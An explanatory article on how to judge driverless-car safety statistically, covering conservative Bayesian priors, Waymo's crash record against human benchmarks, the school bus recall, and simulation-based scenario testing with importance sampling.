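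After one failure, the worst-case confidence depends on whether the analysis accounts for the type of failure. Suppose the assessor has set a floor only for the total failure rate. That floor is consistent with believing that all the monitor's failures are false alarms and that it cannot miss a danger. If the log then records a missed danger, the worst-case confidence falls to zero, and no number of correct decisions will restore it. An assessor whose log records only "one failure" would calculate that confidence can recover. The assessor must justify a separate floor for each type of failure to avoid the zero result, even though it looks absurd and few engineers would hold the belief behind it. Even with separate floors, after about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure of known type, restoring 95 percent confidence takes roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions, a thousand times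 as many as in an analysis that ignores the type. When the type is unknown, the paper's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible mix of failures and use the lowest.

### When the tests are not independent

The formula assumes that each mile is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. They add a second unknown, the chance that one failure directly follows another, and again take the worst case. Their example is a protection system with a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, the target associated with the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Three assessors start with 60, 63 and 83 percent confidence that the system meets the target. Each also gives a 5 percent chance that failures cluster and a 5 percent chance that they tend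 to alternate with successes.

If the tests are independent, confidence rises towards certainty as the system passes more tests without a failure. When doubts about independence are included, confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. The possibility that failures cluster causes the fall, because a system whose failures all occur together can be unreliable and still have a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, however many there are. The possibility that failures alternate has no visible effect.

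A simplified version with the car shows why more success can reduce confidence. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the car has one tenth of the human death rate, a 5 percent chance that it is as dangerous as human drivers, and a 5 percent chance that it is equally dangerous but the test routes never include the situations in which it kills. Confidence that the car has the lower death rate rises to 93 percent after about 200 million miles without a death and never reaches 95. It falls to 86 percent after a billion miles and 41 percent after three billion. By then even a car with the lower rate should have caused about three deaths, so a perfect record suggests that the tests cannot detect the danger.

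Popov (2025) makes a related criticism in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*. A single death rate per mile does not distinguish a motorway in light traffic from a city street in snow, and he constructs examples in which this makes even the conservative method too optimistic. In some of them, the predicted rate rises after accident-free driving, which can happen, for instance, if the trial also reveals that difficult conditions are more common than the assessor thought. Salako and Muhammad accept the examples but reply that the method guarantees the worst case only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor supplies. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it leaves the assessor responsible for knowing which conditions matter.

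### Carrying evidence across a software update

Driverless cars change while they are being tested. Littlewood cautiously advised restarting the count of test miles after every change, while a company would prefer to keep all its miles. Zhao and colleagues propose a method between these two. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with this and the assessor's other beliefs.

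Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the update did not reduce safety, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 percent certainty it needs 19 million, compared with about 79 million if the old version had never driven. At 80 percent it needs about 170 million, compared with roughly 190 million, so the old record saves only about 20 million miles.

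Those 170 million miles are more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had direct grounds for trusting the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison. If the engineers have verified the new version just as thoroughly, it would be better to give it its own prior. A company also can't make up for a doubtful update by driving the old version further. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles on the old version increase the number that the new one needs, because they make it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect. In the worst-case prior, that is when the update made things worse.

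The same limit applies when the software stays fixed and the conditions change. In a seasonal example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a car has passed 200 scenarios in the new season. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises confidence from 84 to 90 percent, and more of them add almost nothing. The researchers object to the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it, but they leave software updates to later work.

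Reliability growth models forecast future failures from the trend in past ones. Zhao and colleagues fitted them to 51 months of data on how often cars from Waymo, the former Google project, handed control to human drivers. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests but advise against using them to decide whether a car is safe, because an update can make the car dangerous even when the trend is improving, and the forecast will not change until the next failure.

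### Where the prior confidence comes from

An obvious objection is that nobody has measured q. In the table, an assessor who sets q at 0.95 instead of 0.9 reduces the miles the company must drive by 76 million. A company that wants a licence could therefore choose a favourable q, much as it could have chosen a convenient curve.

The method's developers have proposed several ways to choose q. Zhao and colleagues would take the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of dangerous faults after long use, and reduce it to allow for doubts about the data. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives target, or counting the systems in service that have never failed that way. They acknowledged that both approaches have weaknesses. Salako and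 Muhammad treat q as a judgment with no unique correct value. They recommend using formal procedures to question experts, as US nuclear risk assessments have done, and then repeating the calculation with every value that someone could reasonably defend.

Estimating q from past projects is promising for aircraft software, which has decades of service records, but not for driverless cars. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a development method by its past successes, a q of 0.9 requires eight earlier projects that all met the target. The target here is one tenth of the human death rate, and confirming with classical 95 percent confidence that just one earlier car met it would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

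Trying a range of values helps only if they all lead to the same decision. In the car example, someone might defend any value from 0.7 to 0.95, and the required mileage then ranges from 214 million miles to none. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing q on simple conventional safety functions that engineers can verify, but concede that more research is needed to show how to support a strong enough prior. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can estimate how well a safety monitor works without considering the particular car it monitors. The objection therefore still holds for cars, but the method does replace a curve full of hidden assumptions with a few stated numbers that a regulator can challenge.

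A weakly supported q matters less if the claim covers only a short period. An airliner type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, and flight tests before certification provide perhaps a thousand. Rushby and colleagues argue that the authority initially needs confidence only in the first six months or so with a small fleet, rather than in the whole lifetime. Six months without a failure then support confidence in the next six with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues developed this into a method for deciding how fast a fleet of driverless cars may grow. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives further worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure.

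Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and the system then runs for six months without a failure. Even under the worst prior consistent with that confidence, the chance that it will complete the same amount of operation again without failure is 97 percent. An observer with no prior knowledge could claim only 50 percent. The assessor's figure falls to 93 percent if the second period involves ten times as much operation. For the first six months, before there is any operating record, it is the initial 90 percent.

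## What the record of driverless cars shows and leaves out

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's online results, which were still the latest in late November. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a car is as safe as human drivers would take slightly more, 275 million miles without a death. Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) and 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated (357 fewer). The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The miles come from Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million).

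### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The counts for human drivers come from state records of police-reported crashes, which Waymo divides by official estimates of miles driven.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers need to use the same unit. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has done as well as those drivers, yet it would look twice as dangerous when compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both robotaxis and human drivers. The average police-reported crash in the US involves 1.8 vehicles, so the choice of unit makes a large difference.

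NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, while Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury. Correcting for this gives a human benchmark for injury crashes of 3.77 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower instead of 82 percent lower. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, so those may be slightly too low.

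To match the driving conditions, Waymo leaves out freeways, counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because official mileage figures are annual averages.

Like the national death rate, the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but nobody has good mileage figures for such drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that also compares its cars with newer ones. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the general population, and 90 percent fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

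### Serious injuries and deaths

If 55 fewer serious crashes is a reduction of 94.8 percent, the benchmark predicts 58 crashes and Waymo had 3. With so few events, chance could matter a great deal. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of k events, when the expected number is m, is

P(k) = exp(−m) × mᵏ / k!

If the expected number of serious crashes, m, is 8.77, the chance of three or fewer is 2.5 percent. If m is 0.62, the chance of three or more is also 2.5 percent. These values are the ends of the classical 95 percent interval for m. Dividing them by 58, the number expected at the benchmark rate, gives a serious-crash rate between 1 and 15 percent of the benchmark, a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. The interval would include equality with human drivers only if the benchmark were more than six times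 too high.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low to detect a difference. At least two fatal crashes happened in the cities and period that its data cover. In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, an SUV ran at high speed into cars waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. The rider fell into the road, and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to a copy of Waymo's crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* and to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the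 data. A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) give a human benchmark for fatal crashes in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. On non-freeway roads in four of Waymo's urban areas, they counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is twice the national death rate, partly because a two-car crash that kills one person counts twice.

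At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had two, but the 95 percent interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, or 4 to 121 percent of the human figure. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over this mileage about 6 percent of the time. The record therefore suggests, but does not establish, that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths, and any fatal crash missing from the count would weaken the evidence further.

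The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either crash. Counting only the deaths that Waymo's cars caused would give zero, but for a fair comparison, the human benchmark would also have to exclude drivers who were not at fault.

The fall in serious injuries is not enough to infer that there were fewer deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious, so its three serious crashes should include both fatal ones. Among human drivers, only about one serious crash in ten is fatal. Three crashes are far too few to show that the fatal share is different for Waymo, but they are a reason not to assume that it is the same.

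Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, called Waymo's claim to be saving lives already "hype". Using the 3/r rule, he calculated that Waymo, then providing 50,000 rides a week, would need some 20 years at that rate to drive enough miles without a death to support that claim. The miles came much faster, and by September 2026 Waymo was providing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Koopman's statistical objection still holds, because those miles have included deaths.

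### The independent count by IIHS

Teoh and colleagues took the crash reports that all operators filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates and excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, as well as those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. This left 736 incidents. The three researchers then read the operators' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. Each answered yes, maybe or no. They accepted an answer if two of them agreed on it, and discussed the remaining cases. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and kept both groups.

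Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The result depends heavily on what counts as reportable. If the researchers had counted only the 25 definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88 percent below the human rate. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo incidents, it would have been 7.4 per million, nearly twice the human rate. They checked their judgments against the federal data, which recorded police involvement in 16 percent of the incidents they had marked "no", 42 percent of those marked "maybe" and 68 percent of those marked "yes".

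| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The overall human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drove the most miles. Weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage instead lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84, which barely changes the result.

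In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had two crashes there, compared with the 1.9 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The Poisson interval runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's cars could be anywhere from eight times safer than human drivers to nearly four times more dangerous. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

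The choice of benchmark can matter a lot, as it does in San Francisco. The IIHS benchmark there is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its benchmark to about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS figure. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same step brings the two benchmarks within about 2 percent of each other. The remaining gap in San Francisco is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars work, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's method seems fairer here, but it produces a reduction of 90 percent, compared with about 75 percent using the IIHS data.

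Driverless cars also have lower injury figures partly because many of them have nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count, 31 were empty, and Hubbard reports that nearly half of the company's California miles are now driven without a passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 66 percent of comparable human crashes injured someone, against 28 percent of driverless ones. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. They do not explain Waymo's 82 percent reduction in crashes where an airbag inflates, because its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

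Operators write the crash descriptions, and their wording can obscure who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other party. When Jang had a language model read the descriptions of those crashes, it identified the driverless car as the striking party in only 7. This is a reason for caution about the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. But Jang's estimate from the contact data is consistent with that finding. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them.

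### The school bus fault

Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped for one, then drove around its front and along its side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By then, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had likely already happened.

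Waymo explained why some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. It then sometimes classed a car waiting for a stopped bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

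The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses when NHTSA asked the company whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) says the district also reported five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

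On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash.

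In this case the software had stopped the car correctly, but a remote worker gave the wrong answer. Testing the software alone would not have exposed this failure, so a safety claim for the service also has to cover its remote staff.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It was still open in late November. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

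None of these incidents affects Waymo's crash rates, because none led to a crash. The 12 citations came from about seven weeks in which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles, a low rate of one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate does not measure the risk to a child getting off a bus, which depends on how often a car fails when it encounters a stopped bus. The official documents do not give the number of such encounters. Unlike human violations, the incidents were also connected, because every car running the August release had the same fault and could repeat it whenever the circumstances recurred.

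The 100 million miles driven before that release provided no evidence about the fault it introduced, but Waymo's headline figures combine all its releases. Waymo replies that vehicle safety researchers commonly do this and that dividing the data would leave too little for statistical comparison. That is true, but it also means that the record provides little evidence about the current release. At two million miles a week, a release used for two months covers about 17 million miles. Even if it had no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious crash rate would be 0.18 per million miles at 95 percent confidence, not far below the human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo relies on its safety case, not on this record, to justify each new release.

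### Mileage, new conditions and other companies

Waymo and IIHS both calculate the crash rates from mileage that Waymo supplies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators often have both the best data for judging their own systems and an interest in the result. A modest error in the mileage would not change the conclusion here, because Waymo's injury-crash rate would equal the benchmark only if it had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports. Judging by the San Francisco figures, the benchmark seems to be a larger source of uncertainty than the mileage.

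The record also covers a limited range of conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Millions more miles on city streets would not have revealed the freeway fault that led Waymo to recall software for up to 3,871 vehicles in June 2026. The software could let vehicles enter and drive in freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

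So far, Waymo's advantage has carried over from one city to the next. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, and is 87 percent in Atlanta, where it has driven the fewest miles. But Waymo publishes a city's comparison only after it has driven enough miles there for a statistical analysis, so the public learns least about the first months in a new city, when unfamiliar conditions are most likely to cause problems.

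Outsiders can't calculate a comparable crash rate for other companies, which publish little or no mileage. Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. IIHS counted 41 possibly reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars, but that count can't be judged without the mileage. Jang compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage, and finds that driverless cars have proportionally fewer single-vehicle crashes and fewer crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. But the mix doesn't show how often cars crash, so a company whose cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers could have the same mix. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to companies other than Waymo, and they want every operator to report its mileage by month, location and whether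 a human was supervising.

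## Scenario tests and the search for rare failures in simulation

A driverless car on the road meets stopped school buses, sudden lane changes and fallen cargo only by chance. In a scenario test, engineers create these situations deliberately, on a test track or in a simulator, and can repeat them for every software release. They can also search for variations in which the car fails. It is harder to work out what the results imply about failures in real use.

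### A cut-in from recording to result

Suppose engineers want to test how a driverless car responds when another car cuts in ahead of it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* describes four levels of detail for writing such a scenario. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead on a motorway". An abstract scenario expresses this in a form software can read. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a value. In one concrete scenario, the driverless car travels at 30 metres per second and the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 25 metres per second. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, so the *time to collision* is 4 seconds if neither car changes speed.

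The ranges can come from recorded traffic. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used recordings of everyday driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan, from a project that had run for more than two years. They extracted 403,581 lane changes with speeds from 2 to 40 metres per second and gaps from 0.1 to 75 metres. The gap was closing in about 174,000 of them, or one every 7.6 miles. They described each of these by the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. Because the recordings show how often each value occurs, they also provide an operational profile for cut-ins.

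Ordinary traffic contains few crashes, so some recent projects also use crash records. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses them to model how normal driving turns risky. CrashSim, the system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), looks up real crashes that fit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

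For a cut-in, the simulator can be very simple. Suppose the driverless car starts to brake after half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second, while the other car keeps its speed. If the gap closes at c metres per second, the car avoids a collision when the gap is at least

0.5c + c²/12 metres

At 5 metres per second this distance is 4.6 metres, so after a cut-in at 20 metres the car in the example has 15.4 metres to spare. At 15 metres per second the distance is 26.25 metres, and the same cut-in ends in a crash. More elaborate simulators also generate camera images and other traffic that reacts to the car.

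For their test oracle, Zhao, Lam and colleagues counted a crash when the gap fell below zero. Under that rule, a car would pass even if it braked so hard that the vehicle behind ran into it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, argue that an assessment has to include such secondary collisions.

Engineers also need to know when they have tested enough. A common coverage measure divides each parameter into intervals and counts the combinations tested. Three parameters with ten intervals each give 1,000 combinations, but ten parameters give 10 billion. The choice of intervals is arbitrary. The simple car above, closing at 15 metres per second, crashes when the gap is 25 metres and passes when it is 28. If one interval covers gaps from 22.5 to 30 metres, a single test at 28 metres would mark the whole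 combination as covered and safe.

Many official crash-avoidance tests use a short, fixed list of concrete scenarios. These tests are quick and repeatable, but Zhao, Lam and colleagues warn that manufacturers can tune a car to those scenarios.

### Searching for a failure

*Falsification* is a search for any scenario in which the system breaks its safety rule. It needs a score that shows how close a passing run came to failing. For collisions, the usual score is the smallest distance between the vehicles (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Engineers can write a more complicated rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and compute its *robustness*, a number that is positive when a run satisfies the rule and negative when the run breaks it.

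In the cut-in example, the first run scores 15.4 metres. An optimisation program shortens the gap or raises the closing speed, keeps the changes that lower the score, and continues until the score falls below zero. This usually takes far fewer runs than random sampling. But without limits on these values, the program will soon produce a scenario in which a car cuts in 10 centimetres ahead at a fraction of the following vehicle's speed, and no driver could avoid the collision. Corso and colleagues describe searches that penalise scenarios in which other vehicles break traffic laws, which removes some of these useless results.

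Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that a search can almost always find some failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. At each time step the program chooses a disturbance, such as a movement by another vehicle. It gains reward for reaching a failure and loses reward for choosing improbable disturbances. Suppose one crash needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another needs three independent manoeuvres with a probability of 1 in 100 each. The second has a probability of 1 in a million, so the first earns more reward.

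Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator's detailed models of sensors, aircraft and pilots would have been hard to control one by one, so the search selected seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020). Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not. Comparing two software releases in the same way could expose a fault like Waymo's school bus error, if the simulator included stopped school buses.

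Finding the most likely failure helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it does not provide a failure rate, because thousands of less likely failures may together be more probable than that one.

### Importance sampling

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 cut-ins is "tight", with a short gap and a high closing speed, and that a driverless car crashes in 2 percent of tight cut-ins and in no others. Its crash probability is then two per million cut-ins. If engineers simulate tight cut-ins in the same proportion as they occur in traffic, they need about 50 million runs to see 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of the crash probability with a relative standard error of 10 percent.

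*Importance sampling* draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so, like the weighting of the warehouse robot's tests in the dim aisle. If f(x) is the probability of scenario x in real traffic and g(x) its probability in the tests, the estimate from n tests is

p = (1/n) × Σ I(x) × f(x)/g(x)

The sum runs over the tests. I(x) is 1 if test x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and the ratio f(x)/g(x) is the weight of the test.

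Suppose the engineers make half of their tests tight. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 are tight, and about 100 of those end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives the correct crash rate of two per million. The standard error is again about 10 percent, but with 10,000 runs instead of 50 million.

This precision depends on ordinary cut-ins being safe. By the 3/r rule, 5,000 ordinary runs without a crash show only that the crash probability among them is below 6 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence in the classical sense, and that bound is 300 times the estimate. A single crash among the ordinary runs would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. This is a practical concern because, according to a finding cited by Liu and colleagues, over 90 percent of autonomous vehicle crashes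 happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Engineers rarely know in advance which scenarios to favour. With the *cross-entropy method*, they simulate a batch, pick out the most dangerous runs, shift the sampling towards scenarios like those, and repeat. Zhao, Lam and colleagues used it to estimate the crash rate of a simulated car with emergency braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo. They needed 4,020 simulated miles, while ordinary driving would have taken 47 million miles to reach the same precision, about 11,700 times as many.

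Only part of such a speed-up comes from importance sampling. For near-crashes, the reported speed-up was a factor of 2,770. Importance sampling reduced the number of lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 came from leaving out the uneventful miles between lane changes.

### Adding the rest of the traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six interacting vehicles, one of them under test, on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained neural networks to imitate human drivers recorded on that road, and used the cross-entropy method to vary the cars' starting positions, speeds and driving behaviour. One of the two driving systems they tested steered from simulated camera images.

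The sampling method used by O'Kelly and colleagues produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. For the rarest events in one comparison, 100,000 runs gave a standard error of 8.9 per million with their method and 14.1 per million with ordinary simulation, which would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match it. They also report that testing was 10 to 300 times faster per processor than on real roads. With 100 processors it would be 1,000 to 30,000 times faster, but much of that gain comes from running many simulations at once.

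The choice of score affected which failures were found. The score used the time to collision measured from the centre of the car under test, so a vehicle scraping the car's side came closer to that point than one hitting its front or rear. As a result, many of the events that scored as most dangerous were sideswipes.

Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved much larger speed-ups in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulator, the surrounding cars normally behave like recorded human drivers. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Such a network is hard to train because most driving is uneventful. The team therefore removed the uneventful time steps, which made up 99.3 percent of the total in one experiment, from the training data.

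On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed 91,000 tests and ordinary simulation needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. The car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 accelerated tests and 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary ones, so crashes in the accelerated tests had an average weight of about 1/20,000. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, but the 234 million ordinary tests used for the comparison contained only about 37 crashes at the ordinary rate. Such comparisons are still valuable, since one showed that an alternative way of training the network underestimated the crash rate.

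Feng and colleagues then drove a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual traffic on two test tracks. They reached their target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, too many for anyone to run on a track to check the result. The experiments also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, not conditions such as weather.

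### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Suppose a catalogue contains 900 tight cut-ins and 100 ordinary ones. Car A crashes in 18 of the tight ones and passes 98.2 percent of the catalogue. Car B crashes in one of the ordinary ones and passes 99.9 percent. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 cut-ins in real traffic is tight, and that each car crashes in each type at the same rate as in the catalogue. Car A then crashes twice per million cut-ins and car B about 10,000 times, so car B crashes about 5,000 times as often despite its higher pass rate.

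Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and three colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that, with current practice, engineers cannot tell when to stop testing or how much risk remains. As with the warehouse robot's odd cases, engineers must weight each class of scenario by how often it occurs to get a failure rate, even when the catalogue has complete coverage.

The paper also argues that, contrary to common belief, scenario tests are not always better at finding faults. Suppose engineers either divide 10,000 tests equally among 100 classes of scenario or draw 10,000 situations at random from normal driving. Tight cut-ins, a class that makes up 1 in 10,000 situations in this example, get 100 of the scenario tests and about one of the random tests. If the car crashes in 2 percent of tight cut-ins, the scenario tests have an 87 percent chance of finding the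 fault and the random tests have a 2 percent chance. Now suppose another fault causes a crash in 1 of every 1,000 situations of a class that makes up 30 percent of driving. The scenario tests have about a 10 percent chance of finding this fault and the random tests have a 95 percent chance. In normal driving, it also causes 150 times as many crashes as the first fault.

The best reply is to use the catalogue to test known situations and to estimate the failure rate separately. Liu and colleagues propose a test of basic competence, similar to a human driving test, in which the car has to handle situations such as cut-ins at several levels of difficulty. Their second test places the car in simulated traffic based on recorded driving and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate.

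The reply works well for cut-ins. They occur once every 7.6 miles, so car A's two crashes per million cut-ins equal one cut-in crash per 3.8 million miles. The reply is much weaker for situations that are rare in the recordings or missing from them, such as a child running after a ball or a mattress falling from a truck. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies the same requirement to the road-test distance in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. The distance follows the 3/r rule, and it supports the claim only if the tests sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones.

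### Checking the simulator against the road

A simulator can give a wrong failure rate because its traffic or its physics is wrong. If tight cut-ins actually make up 1 in 2,000 of the total, the estimate of two crashes per million should be ten. Engineers who discover this can recalculate the weights without running new simulations. An error in the physics is harder to fix. Suppose the simulator assumes the dry-road braking of the earlier example, but a wet road reduces it from 6 to 4 metres per second squared. When the gap closes at 10 metres per second, the car then needs 17.5 metres instead of 13.3. The simulator will wrongly count every cut-in between those distances as safe, and running it a million more times will make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

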